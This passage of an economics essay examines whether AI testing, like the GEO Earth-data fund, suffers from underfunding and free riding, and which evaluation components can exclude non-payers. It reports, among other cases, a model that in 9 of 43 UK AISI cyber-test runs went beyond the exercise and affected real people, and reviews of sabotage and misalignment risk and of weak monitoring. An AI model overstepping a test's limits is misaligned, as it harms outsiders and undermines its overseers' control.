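The motive for the cut matters for any prediction about AI testing, because one government's review of all its international commitments is not a general feature of public goods. Dependence on one large donor, which made the cut so damaging, does look general. If the United States had paid 22 per cent of the 2024 total, its share of the UN budget, and other members had made up the rest, the same proportional cut would have cost the fund about 0.9 million francs instead of 1.66 million. The money stopped because of a political decision, but by this rough measure dependence on one donor explains almost half of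 the loss.

The United States had itself argued in March 2025 that more members should contribute, and in May it backed the advice of the Mid-Term Evaluation, a 2021 review of GEO, to broaden the funding base. The largest contributor to a shared effort often makes this argument, and Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected the smaller ones not to be persuaded.

GEO was looking for donors before the American cuts. A report of the committee's meeting in late 2021 shows that it was running a pledge campaign alongside its budget for 2022. In March 2025 the secretariat told members that fundraising task forces set up in recent years had produced limited results. This record is the best evidence that GEO's reliance on a few donors was a long-standing problem. Reviewers had pointed it out in 2021, and in 2024 two donors still supplied most of the money.

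### Why the budgets cannot show a shortfall

It is harder to establish whether GEO received too little money than who paid, and its budgets are a poor guide. In 2024 the secretariat spent 4.58 million francs of an approved 4.636 million, nearly 99 per cent, and had enough income to cover it. Someone who read only those figures would conclude that GEO had all the money it needed.

The figures match because the secretariat plans its spending around the income it expects and may not commit money it does not have. In the four-state example, an archive that expected to receive 4 would budget 4 and meet that budget every year, although 25 would serve its users best. A shortfall against such a budget measures how far donations fell below the forecast. The third of expected income that did not arrive in 2025 is therefore evidence of a shock, but it does not show whether 5.2 million would have been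 enough.

The same problem is clearer in the 2026 budget. The secretariat proposed 4.3 million francs and faced a possible gap of 1.1 million. If it had proposed 3.2 million and dismissed more staff, the accounts would have shown no gap, but GEO could have done less.

Long-term promises do not make the forecasts much more reliable. At the end of 2024, donors had agreed to give GEO another 2.6 million francs in future years, but all of it depended on approval of their national budgets. The comparable figure a year earlier was 2.7 million. The accountants were right to leave both sums out of GEO's assets.

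Unfunded work that members want is better evidence, and GEO has a fair amount of it. In May 2025, the United States and China noted that some activities in the secretariat's operating plan could not start without more money and outside expertise. Senegal gave the example of reviving coordination between GEO's regional groups. The team redesigning GEO's data infrastructure asked for at least 60,000 a year to keep going. In September, the EU complained that proposals for new projects did nothing for unfunded secretariat posts.

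The dispute over hiring a fundraiser reveals more than any of these lists, because governments had to choose. In March 2025 the secretariat wanted to hire a professional fundraiser, with the core budget and the ecosystems project each paying half the cost. The United States supported the idea, arguing that GEO was competing with some of the best fundraisers in the world. Italy thought that raising money was the director's job. China, the EU, France and South Africa worried that the new post would come at the expense of the team that serves members, which was about to shrink from three people to two. Representatives of several of the world's largest economies spent part of two days discussing whether the secretariat could afford this one post. Members evidently valued both the new post and the one being cut, and a modest increase in contributions would have paid for both.

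Some unfunded work may not be worth paying for. France opposed spending an estimated 100,000 to 110,000 francs on consultants to redesign GEO's operating model, and wanted the secretariat to concentrate on services to members. The EU asked for realism about the operating plan. If the members who would have to pay for an activity think it is not worth its cost, its lack of funding is not evidence of under-contribution. Samuelson's condition depends on what the activity is worth to all users together, and a secretariat that wants to grow is not a neutral judge of that.

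The Mid-Term Evaluation came from outside this annual bargaining and predates the American cuts, so it is harder to dismiss as a plea for jobs. But its advice to broaden the funding base identifies a risk rather than a shortfall, because a fund that depends too much on two donors can still have enough money as long as both pay.

An estimate of what GEO's work is worth to its users would settle the argument over the right size of its budget. In March 2025 the director proposed a study of the economic impact of GEO's activities, to help persuade governments to fund it over the long term, and the secretariat later began looking for a consultant to write an "investment case". The EU opposed paying for one until core tasks had secure funding, and GEO postponed the decision to the October meeting. The EU's position was reasonable for an office that had just lost four people, but it meant that members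 would keep arguing about the budget without an estimate. A study written to attract donors would also probably have overestimated the value of GEO's work.

### The case for a small secretariat

The EU defends the present arrangement, in which members and their partners carry out the projects and the secretariat only helps them. It considers this model a success. Germany supports this position, and France likewise wants money to go to services and the work programme. If they are right, a budget of 4 or 5 million francs is low because linking other people's data does not require a large office.

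GEO's record supports this view, since it has run for twenty years on such budgets and its members have kept adding data. The view also fits the theory, because the first few staff of a coordinating office probably do the most good, just as the first few millions do in the four-state example. No one has measured what users lost when the staff fell from 18 to 14. Less travel and no staff training may have made little difference to a hydrologist looking for rainfall records.

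But a secretariat that needs little money can still get too little. The EU, which argues for a small secretariat, also called the unfunded posts a pressing challenge and wanted communication and services to members treated as core tasks. By October 2025 the office had no communications staff. So by the end of 2025 the secretariat was too small even by the standard of the members who want it small. The case that it was too small in 2024 is weaker, because the budget balanced and all 18 posts existed that year. That case rests on the unfunded work and on the argument that 14 payers will pay less than a service is worth to more than a hundred users.

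## Why governments share Earth data they have already paid for

Only 14 members paid into the GEO Trust Fund in 2024, but *GEOSS Platform data content and use* (Boldrini, Nativi and colleagues, 2023) counted 196 organisations that supply data to GEOSS. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 59 of those organisations are in the United States alone, but GEO seems to find it much easier to get data than money. The most likely reason is that the data already exist. A country that wants to forecast its own storms has to run weather stations whether or not GEO exists, and once the readings are on a computer, letting foreigners copy them costs very little.

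### How joint products change the prediction

Such readings are a joint product, like Portugal's army, which served both Portugal and NATO. The four-state example left out joint products. Its states paid only for a shared archive, and they paid a total of 4 when the best total was 25.

Suppose instead that each state needs weather stations for its own forecasts. The large state needs $10 million worth and each small state $5 million worth, and more stations would not improve any state's own forecasts. If all four publish their readings, and a dollar spent on stations adds as much to the archive as a dollar paid in directly, G reaches 25 without any agreement. No state wants to change what it spends, because spending less would worsen its own forecasts and another dollar would bring even the large state only 40 cents of benefit from a better archive.

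G reaches the best total only because the domestic needs in the example happen to add up to it. If each state needed half as many stations, G would stop at 12.5, and the large state would still gain only 57 cents from spending another dollar. Governments produce as much data as they need at home, and nothing pushes that amount towards what all the users together would want.

A quarrel between the states also does less damage. In the original example, the total fell by three quarters when the large state stopped paying. If that state loses interest in the archive but still has storms to forecast, it will keep its stations, and it saves almost nothing by hiding the readings. The danger now comes from its domestic budget. If it closes its stations, the archive loses 10 of its 25, and the other three states have no say.

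Joint products don't solve the funding problem for things that no state needs for itself. Each state already knows where its own records are, so a catalogue of all four states' readings does little to improve its own forecasts. The states would have to fund the catalogue separately, and the original theory still predicts that they would pay too little.

### What governments spend at home

China reported spending 132 million yuan at home on GEO's work programme. Its cash payment to the Trust Fund in 2024 was at most about a ninth of that, even if China gave everything that did not come from the United States or the European Union. The comparison is rough, because the 132 million may cover several years and may include work that nobody abroad will use. In May 2025, China asked GEO to combine cash, project money and in-kind support in one budget framework, which would make China look like a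 much bigger contributor.

Landsat, a series of American satellites, has photographed the world's land since 1972. Landsat 8, launched in 2013, cost about $855 million. The US Geological Survey, which keeps the archive, used to sell the images for about $600 each. In its best year, 2001, it sold about 25,000, which at that price would have brought in $15 million, less than 2% of the cost of Landsat 8. The agency made the whole archive free at the end of 2008, and users downloaded more than a million images in the first year, about 40 times as many as it had sold in 2001.

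Download counts overstate the gain from free access, because people download free images that they would never have bought and may never look at. But free access also made new kinds of work possible. In 2013, researchers mapped global forest loss using more than 650,000 Landsat images, which would have cost almost $400 million at the old price, more than any university would have paid.

The United States charged for access to the Landsat archive for decades, and in 2018 it considered charging again. The images are free because the government decided that wide use was worth more to it than the fees.

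The European Union made the same choice for Copernicus, its Earth observation programme, which has a budget of about €5.4 billion for 2021 to 2027. That is several hundred times what the EU pays into the Trust Fund each year. Boldrini and colleagues found that one Copernicus website supplied about 60 per cent of the dataset records in GEOSS. By that measure, GEOSS depends more on one provider for data than the Trust Fund depended on the United States for money. But counting records overstates the EU's role, because each satellite picture counts as one record, while fifty years of readings from a river gauge may also count as one.

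Writing in EOmag in 2009, Michael Williams argued that free riding does GEOSS no serious harm. He contrasted it with the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, where some governments might have enjoyed the protection without paying to replace the chemicals, and with infectious disease, which can survive in one uncooperative country and spread again from there. A country that reads GEOSS data without contributing takes nothing away from the others. Williams was right about that, but the members may still provide too little. In the original four-state example, the archive is far too small even though the small states don't harm the large one by reading it.

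### What GEO asks members to share

GEO's members have agreed on principles for sharing data, though GEO cannot order a government to publish anything. In their 2005 plan, they promised "full and open exchange" of whatever they shared within GEOSS, with allowance for international agreements and national law. In 2009 they defined this as access with little delay and few restrictions, on the same terms for everyone, for no more than the cost of copying and distribution. In Mexico City in 2015 they made open data the default. Anyone may use open data free of charge for any purpose, though a provider may ask users to register and credit the source.

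A member may restrict use of its data where national law or policy or an international agreement rules out open data, although it should restrict as little as possible and charge no more than the cost of copying and distribution. These exceptions are wide because governments write their own laws and policies, so they can usually create an exception if they want one.

The governments that agreed to the 2005 wording disagreed about what it meant. *Towards Voluntary Interoperable Open Access Licenses for the Global Earth Observation System* (Onsrud, Campbell and van Loenen, 2010) reports that some countries wanted members to give up all rights in the data they registered, so that anyone could use them as freely as US federal records. Others thought the promise covered only data from research paid for entirely with public money, and that agencies could keep charging for the rest.

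This often left users unable to find out whether they were allowed to use a dataset. Someone who built a map from fourteen datasets had to look up fourteen sets of conditions, some of which probably conflicted. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each deliberate breach of copyright. Onsrud and colleagues concluded that GEOSS, then a prototype, offered very little that an ordinary web search did not, and they proposed a small set of standard licences. The 2015 principles dealt with part of the problem by making unrestricted use the default.

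Compliance is hard to measure. Some time after its 2019 summit in Canberra, GEO reported that fewer than half of its member governments had national rules or policies that enabled their agencies to share Earth data openly. Agencies in the other countries may still share their data, since they can publish without a national policy, but a new minister or agency head could easily reverse the practice. GEO also found that some providers feared losing income, because the principles do not let them charge for reuse. The argument from joint products is weaker for a weather agency that relies partly on sales, because publishing can cost it income.

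GEO credits its first set of principles with moving "a few" members and organisations from restricted to open data. This modest claim fits an observation from the economic literature, cited in *International cooperation on Earth Observation in the course of GEOSS* (Heumesser and Obersteiner, 2007), that agreements to provide public goods tend to record what the parties were already doing.

### Plenty of data, poorly labelled

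Boldrini and colleagues report that the GEOSS database held more than 42 million records by 2021, up from 1.8 million in a 2017 study. GEO gives a figure of 400 million, evidently because it counts differently. Boldrini's team left out data that the platform can search but does not copy into its database.

Many of these records are hard to find because their labels are incomplete. About two thirds do not list the organisation that created the data, a tenth list no organisation at all, and most have no summary. "Unknown" was one of the five most common keywords. The large satellite agencies attach no keywords to individual images, so a search for "satellite" would miss most satellite images.

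Boldrini and colleagues estimated that if GEO helped a handful of the largest providers to complete their records, more than 90 per cent of all records would have every label the team checked. But an agency that took a picture for its own purposes already knows what it shows, so the label is useful only to others. An agency will share data it already has, but may stop if sharing takes extra work. GEO could make the labels compulsory, but the team warned that this might drastically reduce the amount of data that providers share.

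Search requests on the GEOSS website also fell, from about 78,000 in 2017 to about 60,000 in 2021, or 23 per cent. Boldrini and colleagues suggest several causes, including the end of GEO's workshops for data providers and the growth of commercial cloud services that offer satellite data. The loss of the workshops suggests weak coordination, but the growth of cloud services suggests that the GEOSS website may be less necessary than it was. Users have lost little if they can get the same images from a company that hosts them to attract customers.

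### Why countries don't plan their observations together

Besides publishing the data they have, governments could plan their observations together, so that two countries don't both pay for one measurement while nobody makes another. Heumesser reviewed models of how countries might form groups to do this. Economists had mostly developed these models for companies that do research together.

In these models, identical countries invest in research that makes their environmental policies cheaper to carry out. The *spillover rate* is the fraction of what each country learns, from none to all, that leaks to the others. The countries also compete, as companies do in a market, so each loses when another's costs fall.

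Spillovers discourage research when countries act alone. In a model that the economist Joanna Poyago-Theotoky published in 1995, each of ten countries does only a tenth as much research when all findings spill over to the others as when none do. With full spillovers, each country benefits from the research of all ten, so its costs fall by exactly as much as they would without spillovers, and it spends far less on research. But the countries miss the much larger gain they could have had by planning together.

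If some countries form a group and share everything inside it, the best group for all countries together includes all or nearly all of them. The group that forms tends to be smaller. In Poyago-Theotoky's model, the members keep others out because a newcomer helps to pay for research but also becomes a stronger competitor, and beyond a certain size the members lose more from the competition than they save. They have less reason to refuse newcomers when the spillover rate is high, since outsiders already know most of what the group knows, and the group can include everyone if all of its knowledge spreads to outsiders.

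In a model by Sang-Seung Yi and Hyukseung Shin (2000), the opposite is true when spillovers are high, meaning that research leaks to outsiders as freely as to members. Outsiders then do better than members because they get the results while doing less of the work. In simulations with up to nine countries, a group of all the countries never held together when there were five or more.

The two models give different results because they use different tests. Poyago-Theotoky looks for the group size that suits members best, while Yi and Shin check whether a member would do better by leaving. The second test is the relevant one for open data, because GEO's members have no reason to fear that a newcomer will learn their secrets.

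GEO's membership of 117 countries doesn't necessarily refute Yi and Shin, because joining means much less in GEO than in the models. In the models, countries that join a group choose their spending to benefit the whole group. GEO's members still choose their satellites for themselves, so GEO may hardly count as a group by the models' standard.

Some of Heumesser's assumptions fit Earth observation badly. One is that countries compete, which they often do not, since a better rainfall forecast in Kenya does not make Japan worse off. Heumesser also assumes that a country releases as much data as its research produces. This rules out a government that collects a lot of data and publishes little of it, which is the problem GEO's principles address.

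Heumesser describes two remedies. One is to link the research agreement to a club good, such as a trade deal, so that a country must sign both or neither. In the four-state example, a small state gains 3 if it alone leaves the agreement, so a trade deal worth more than 3 to that state would keep it in. But access to a market is worth less to each country as more countries get it. Linked negotiations are also complicated, and Heumesser recommends them mainly for talks between two countries.

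The other remedy is to allow several groups, so that countries with deserts can work together on deserts and countries with rainforests on forests. In Yi and Shin's model, the countries do more research in total if each group may refuse new members, even though the results are open to all. If anyone may join any group, members of a large group move to smaller ones, where they do less research and still read everyone's results. Letting small groups refuse them keeps them in the large one. GEO had already divided its work into 42 tasks when Heumesser wrote, but any willing government or organisation could join a task, so GEO had the rule that produces less research in the model.

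Both remedies need an outside body that can enforce the rules, and GEO has no such power. Heumesser therefore hoped that pioneer countries would release their data first and encourage others to follow. The opening of Landsat in 2008 fits this pattern, and the EU chose free access for Copernicus a few years later. But the EU also wanted European companies to build products on the data, so it may not have needed another country's encouragement.

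### What participants get out of it

Governments decide what to spend on satellites, but individual scientists and officials do much of the work of sharing the data. *Identifying benefits and challenges arising from the voluntary provision of GEOSS* (Heumesser, Fritz and Obersteiner, 2011) reports the first results of a survey of people who worked on GEOSS tasks. *Benefits and challenges of voluntary contribution to GEOSS* (Heumesser, Fritz and colleagues, 2012) is a fuller study.

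Respondents thought people contributed rather little, and blamed a lack of funds, commitment or organisation. They also named rewards that went only to those who took part, including new contacts, attention for their own work, and the company of motivated colleagues. These rewards are a club good, since scientists who only download the data don't receive them. They help explain why people volunteer for GEOSS tasks when they could use the results without helping.

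The survey was exploratory, and its respondents were already involved in GEO, which made them the most likely to see some benefit in it. It cannot show why others stayed away. The rewards also do not reach the officials who control the money. A hydrologist may build a career on an international project, but the finance ministry that pays for the travel gains very little from the hydrologist's new contacts. Respondents suggested increasing participation through more financial support and more publicity for GEOSS.

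### Which parts go short

Governments with large needs of their own pay for a great deal of Earth data, so its production does not depend on generosity towards GEO. The shortage appears in work that no government needs for itself, such as completing the labels and maintaining GEO's data infrastructure.

Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because the total, 42 million records, is so large. Boldrini and colleagues found that the records cover Europe and the United States most densely, and land better than ocean. The places people searched for most included Europe, but also Nepal, southern India, Southeast Asia, Central America and parts of Africa, especially Uganda. Satellites pass over all these places, but many measurements need instruments on the ground. A rich country has little reason to put a rain gauge in Uganda, and a country that would benefit from the gauge may be unable to afford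 it. Such gaps need not result from free riding, and a data-sharing principle cannot fill them because the data were never collected.

### By-products in AI testing

Some shared AI testing comes from spending that would happen anyway, so it doesn't require anyone to donate to a common fund. The UK institute needed Inspect for its own tests, and releasing it to others cost little more. Companies test their models before selling them and record failures so that engineers can fix them. Academics write benchmarks partly to build their reputations.

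If AI testing follows the pattern of Earth data, there should be plenty of testing software and new benchmarks, but too little of the work that nobody needs for themselves, such as getting laboratories to agree on common formats or correcting a benchmark after its authors have moved on. Tests may also be scarce for harms to people who are not the developer's customers, or in languages that few customers speak, much as rain gauges are scarce in Uganda.

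An AI developer may find it much harder than a weather agency does to release data it produced for its own use. Rainfall records are just as useful to the agency after it publishes them, but a developer's published test questions may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Publishing records of failures could also help a competitor or a lawyer suing the developer. Companies could therefore spend heavily on testing and still share very little of what they learn.

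## Who can be kept out of AI tests, benchmarks and models

A developer can withhold its test results because nobody else has the model, whereas a weather agency can't take back rainfall records it has already published. This difference casts some doubt on the third premise of the argument from GEO, that shared AI evaluation resembles GEO in the respects that matter. If a fund for AI testing could exclude everyone who didn't pay, people would have a reason to pay, and the fund might avoid GEO's troubles. Whether it could exclude them depends on what people are sharing and who controls access to it.

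### Safety and the tools that produce it

In March 2025 sixteen researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and elsewhere published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which makes a case for that description and then raises many doubts about it. The case is that AI risks spread across borders. Protection from an AI system that its operators can no longer control would be a global public good, like a stable climate. If a developer in California makes such an accident less likely, people in Peru are safer too, and the developer can't charge them for it.

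The paper separates safety from the tools that produce it. Computing power, research money and specialists are excludable and also rival, since a chip running one laboratory's test can't run another's at the same time. Research findings are harder to keep private. Intellectual property law may restrict them for a while, but researchers in this field usually post their papers publicly. According to the paper, people could share open-source tests widely without making them less valuable, but governments might keep such tools private to protect a technological lead, even where sharing would make everybody safer.

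The argument from GEO is about the tools used to make AI safer, such as tests, benchmarks and models. Safer AI could benefit everyone even if a company keeps outsiders from using the tests that made it safer.

The researchers are also unsure that the label would help. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may excuse the few companies and governments that create most of the risk. Companies may do less safety research if they expect to have to give the results away. Critics of climate agreements have complained that the language of global public goods implies that all countries should make an equal effort on a problem that a few caused. Poorer countries could make the same complaint about AI.

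Another doubt is that work on safety can also make models more capable, which the paper calls the safety-capability paradox. The paper lists testing protocols among the tools that researchers can separate from capabilities, and evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning among those they can't. A fixed list of questions may therefore be easier to share than a test in which one powerful model probes another.

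The paper ends with research questions instead of recommendations. One is in what ways, if any, testing frameworks are public goods. The answer differs by component.

### Which components are open to all

A *private good* is both rival and excludable, like a sandwich. A *common good* is rival but not excludable, like fish in the open ocean, where each boat's catch leaves fewer for the rest.

| Component | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Who can shut users out? | Closest kind of good |
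|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | No | Nobody, after release | Public good |
| Published benchmark | Reading it does not, but training on it does | Nobody, after publication | Common good |
| Held-out test | A little, because each use risks a leak | The test's owner | Club good |
| Test results | No | The developer or the tester, until publication | Club good, then public good |
| Skilled evaluators | Yes | The evaluators and their employers | Private good |
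| Access to a model before release | Somewhat | The developer | Club good |

Testing software is the hardest to keep people from using. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, under an open licence, so it can't stop anyone from using existing copies. But it could keep future versions to itself, and the existing copies may soon stop working with new models if nobody updates them.

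Skilled evaluators are an ordinary private good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, moved into the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. While they study Claude, they can't study a Google model. A fund can't quickly hire more evaluators either, because the work takes years to learn.

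Access to an unreleased model is a club good that gets crowded as testers are added. Many testers can query the model at the same time, so access is less scarce than the testers are. But each tester uses computing power and engineers' time, usually in the short period before a launch, and adds to the risk of a leak.

Copying a finished test result is free, and the result becomes a public good once someone publishes it. Until then, who may read it usually depends on the agreement between the developer and the tester.

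Only the software fits the argument from GEO without adjustment. It is also probably one of the cheapest items in the table, and a single government can have enough reason to pay for it to meet its own needs, as happened with Inspect. The software has therefore done rather well without a common fund.

### Why some tests have to stay secret

A published benchmark also resembles a public good, but if a developer trains a model on it, the model's score no longer measures its ability. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can happen by accident, because websites copy the questions and answers, and developers then train on text from those websites.

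One way to measure contamination is to write a second test that no model can have been trained on. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems published in 2021. They wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty and kept them private. A model that had really learned arithmetic should do equally well on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and those that could more easily reproduce the published problems tended to drop more. The strongest models dropped little or not at all. Contamination therefore distorted the comparison between models, which is what buyers mainly want from a benchmark.

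A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. In a 2025 paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, researchers gave models only the written description of each bug and asked which file contained it. Without seeing the code, the best model named the right file 76 per cent of the time. On bugs from projects outside the benchmark, no model did better than 53 per cent. Some of the gap may come from differences between the projects, but a model that names the right file without seeing any is probably relying on memorised information. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It had found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty scoring.

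When a developer trains on benchmark questions, it mostly harms others. Its own score improves, while its customers lose a way to compare products and its more careful competitors look worse than they are. A company that filters benchmark questions out of its training data pays for the filtering and may also drop in the rankings, much like a fishing crew that throws back small fish while other boats keep theirs.

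Held-out tests avoid most of the problem. MLCommons, for example, keeps the official questions of its AILuminate benchmark secret and gives developers a separate set to practise on. But when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the test's owner has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to store them. Owners also have to keep writing new questions as old ones leak, and outside researchers can't check the secret questions for mistakes.

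GEO has never needed this kind of exclusion, and its rule that data should be open by default would ruin a held-out test within a model generation or two. A good test needs some exclusion to stay useful, whoever pays for it. Its owner can still publish the questions after replacing them, so that others can check the old results.

### How developers decide who may test

Anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale, within the developer's limits. Even direct competitors do it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared testing first among the ways AI companies could work together, and cites a trial by OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published its findings.

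The exchange revealed differences that a company testing only its own models could have missed. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

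At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. It said that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI, one of the best-equipped testers in the world, could therefore examine Claude only as far as Anthropic permitted. The models in the trial were already on sale, so none of the findings could have delayed a launch.

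Developers also decide how much access a tester gets. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Testers who had access only to the public version with safeguards might never have seen this behaviour.

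The same incident gives developers a legitimate reason to be selective about who gets access to their models. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was its standard practice until it later stopped doing so. If an experienced government laboratory can cause harm by accident, a company may reasonably hesitate to give the same access to everyone who asks.

The terms of a test matter as much as its depth, and the terms Anthropic gave METR varied considerably within a year. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed the following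 month, METR read an unredacted report and judged whether Anthropic's cuts were justified. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR published a review under tighter terms that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to cut any part of their review or block it. It did neither, although the reviewers made small changes after hearing its comments. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had been low that July, as Anthropic claimed. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

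By then Anthropic had announced a much more generous arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team roughly the access that employees have. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes but kept the right to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

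Deeper access did not give the public more of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study, a wider right than it had announced three weeks earlier, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what had been removed. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

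Jurkovic and colleagues had nothing redacted, but they had seen only one report. The November team saw far more but could show readers less of the evidence that had persuaded it. This is probably because a tester who learns a company's secrets has more to leave out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should push hard against such omissions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets outsiders tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one.

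Finally, developers choose which evaluators get access to their models. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October 2026 it was in early talks with several other organisations. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to access, so a university laboratory in Nairobi, like any other evaluator, would still have to ask for it.

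### When a government insists

A government can force a developer based in its country to withdraw a model. A US executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

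A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products for nearly three weeks will probably not treat the next request for access as optional. So a developer has less control over who tests its models than its contracts with METR suggest, at least when its own government wants access. Other governments have less to bargain with. The European Union can threaten to close a large market, but most of GEO's 117 members could not get a model withdrawn worldwide.

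Access for one government does not mean access for the rest. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If the administration learns something alarming about a model from its early access, it can decide whether to tell anyone, including the governments of countries where the model is about to go on sale.

### What the four states would do with a lock on the archive

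The earlier example of four states and a shared archive shows how much easier a club good is to fund than a public good. A small state nets 5 by staying in the agreement to spend 25 and 8 by leaving, because it can still read everything for free, so the agreement fails.

Now suppose the archive admits only states that pay. A small state nets 5 inside the agreement and nothing if it leaves, so it pays. Even if it built its own archive, it would net at most 1, by spending 1. The large state also stays, because it nets 10 inside the agreement and would net 4 on its own. Total spending stays at 25, the best level for the four together, even though each state considers only its own interest.

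This result depends on members being willing to enforce the rule. Once the archive exists, the others lose nothing by letting in a state that hasn't paid, and they may have diplomatic reasons to do so. A small state that expects them to give in won't pay. A club therefore has to settle its rules in advance and probably has to turn somebody away at least once.

It also matters who owns the archive. Suppose a company builds it and charges every state the same price for access. A small state would pay at most 2√G to read an archive of size G. The company earns the most by building an archive of size 16 and charging 8, which brings in 32 from the four states and leaves a profit of 16. This archive is four times as large as when each state decided alone, so exclusion nearly solves the shortage. The large state now nets 8, but the three small states net nothing, down from 4 each when they were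 free riders.

### Why exclusion may not raise money for testing

In the example, whoever needs the money also controls the archive, but in AI testing these are usually different parties. A common fund would need money from governments and companies, while the developers control the models. The fund could refuse to test the model of a company that hadn't paid, but the company might welcome the refusal unless customers or the law required a test. The fund could also withhold its findings from a government that hadn't paid, and that might persuade the government to pay. But the fund would need the developer's permission to get any findings about an unreleased model.

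Developers rarely exclude people to raise money for shared tests. Anthropic removed METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, and a larger contribution to a testing fund would not have led the company to restore it. If developers charged testers for access, they would raise the cost of the work that a common fund is supposed to pay for.

A held-out test is a better candidate because its owner can control who uses it. MLCommons or a similar body could charge developers for an official score. This would raise money as long as customers asked to see the score, but taking payment from the companies whose models are being tested could bias the results.

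Developers can also form their own clubs. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with each other. This information is a club good in the strict sense, since members can pass a warning around with almost no effort and outsiders don't hear it. The public knows very little about how the arrangement works. Felstead also finds that companies worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and that this may deter them from such cooperation even where it would be legal.

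Cotra reports that AI companies have tried private sharing and found it very difficult. Their researchers mostly learn about one another's safety work from published papers and reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy. Rivalry is probably one reason. Poyago-Theotoky's model, in which research groups turn away newcomers that would become stronger competitors, fits AI companies much better than it fits GEO. A club that can exclude others can end up with fewer payers, because its members turn away some who would be willing to pay.

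Outsiders would also keep much of the benefit of testing even if a club kept all its reports secret. When a tester finds a fault and the developer repairs it, both the model's users and people who have never heard of it are safer. In the four-state example, suppose that some share of the archive's value reaches non-payers in this way. A small state that leaves then gets that share of 8, so it will leave if the share is above five eighths. Below that level, exclusion still sustains the agreement.

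Nobody has measured how much of the benefit of AI tests can be kept from non-members, and it surely varies by government. If a government wants early warning of a model's hacking skills so that it can protect its own networks, most of the benefit comes from the confidential report. A government that only wants the model to be safe for its citizens benefits mostly from the repair, which it will receive whether or not it joins. A testing club might therefore attract governments with large security agencies but few others.

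A party that could keep others from using a safety tool may not want to if their use of it also protects that party. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. A government that found a reliable way to detect a dangerous fault in AI models might be just as foolish to hide it from a rival, but in that case it could not use the threat of hiding it to make the rival pay.

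### Countries that could not pay

Exclusion does most harm where a country would benefit from a service but can't afford it. If the example included a fifth state that could spare only 1, and the archive charged 5, that state would be shut out, although letting it in would cost the others nothing. The club could charge by ability to pay, as the United Nations does, but then it would have to find out which members were really as poor as they claimed.

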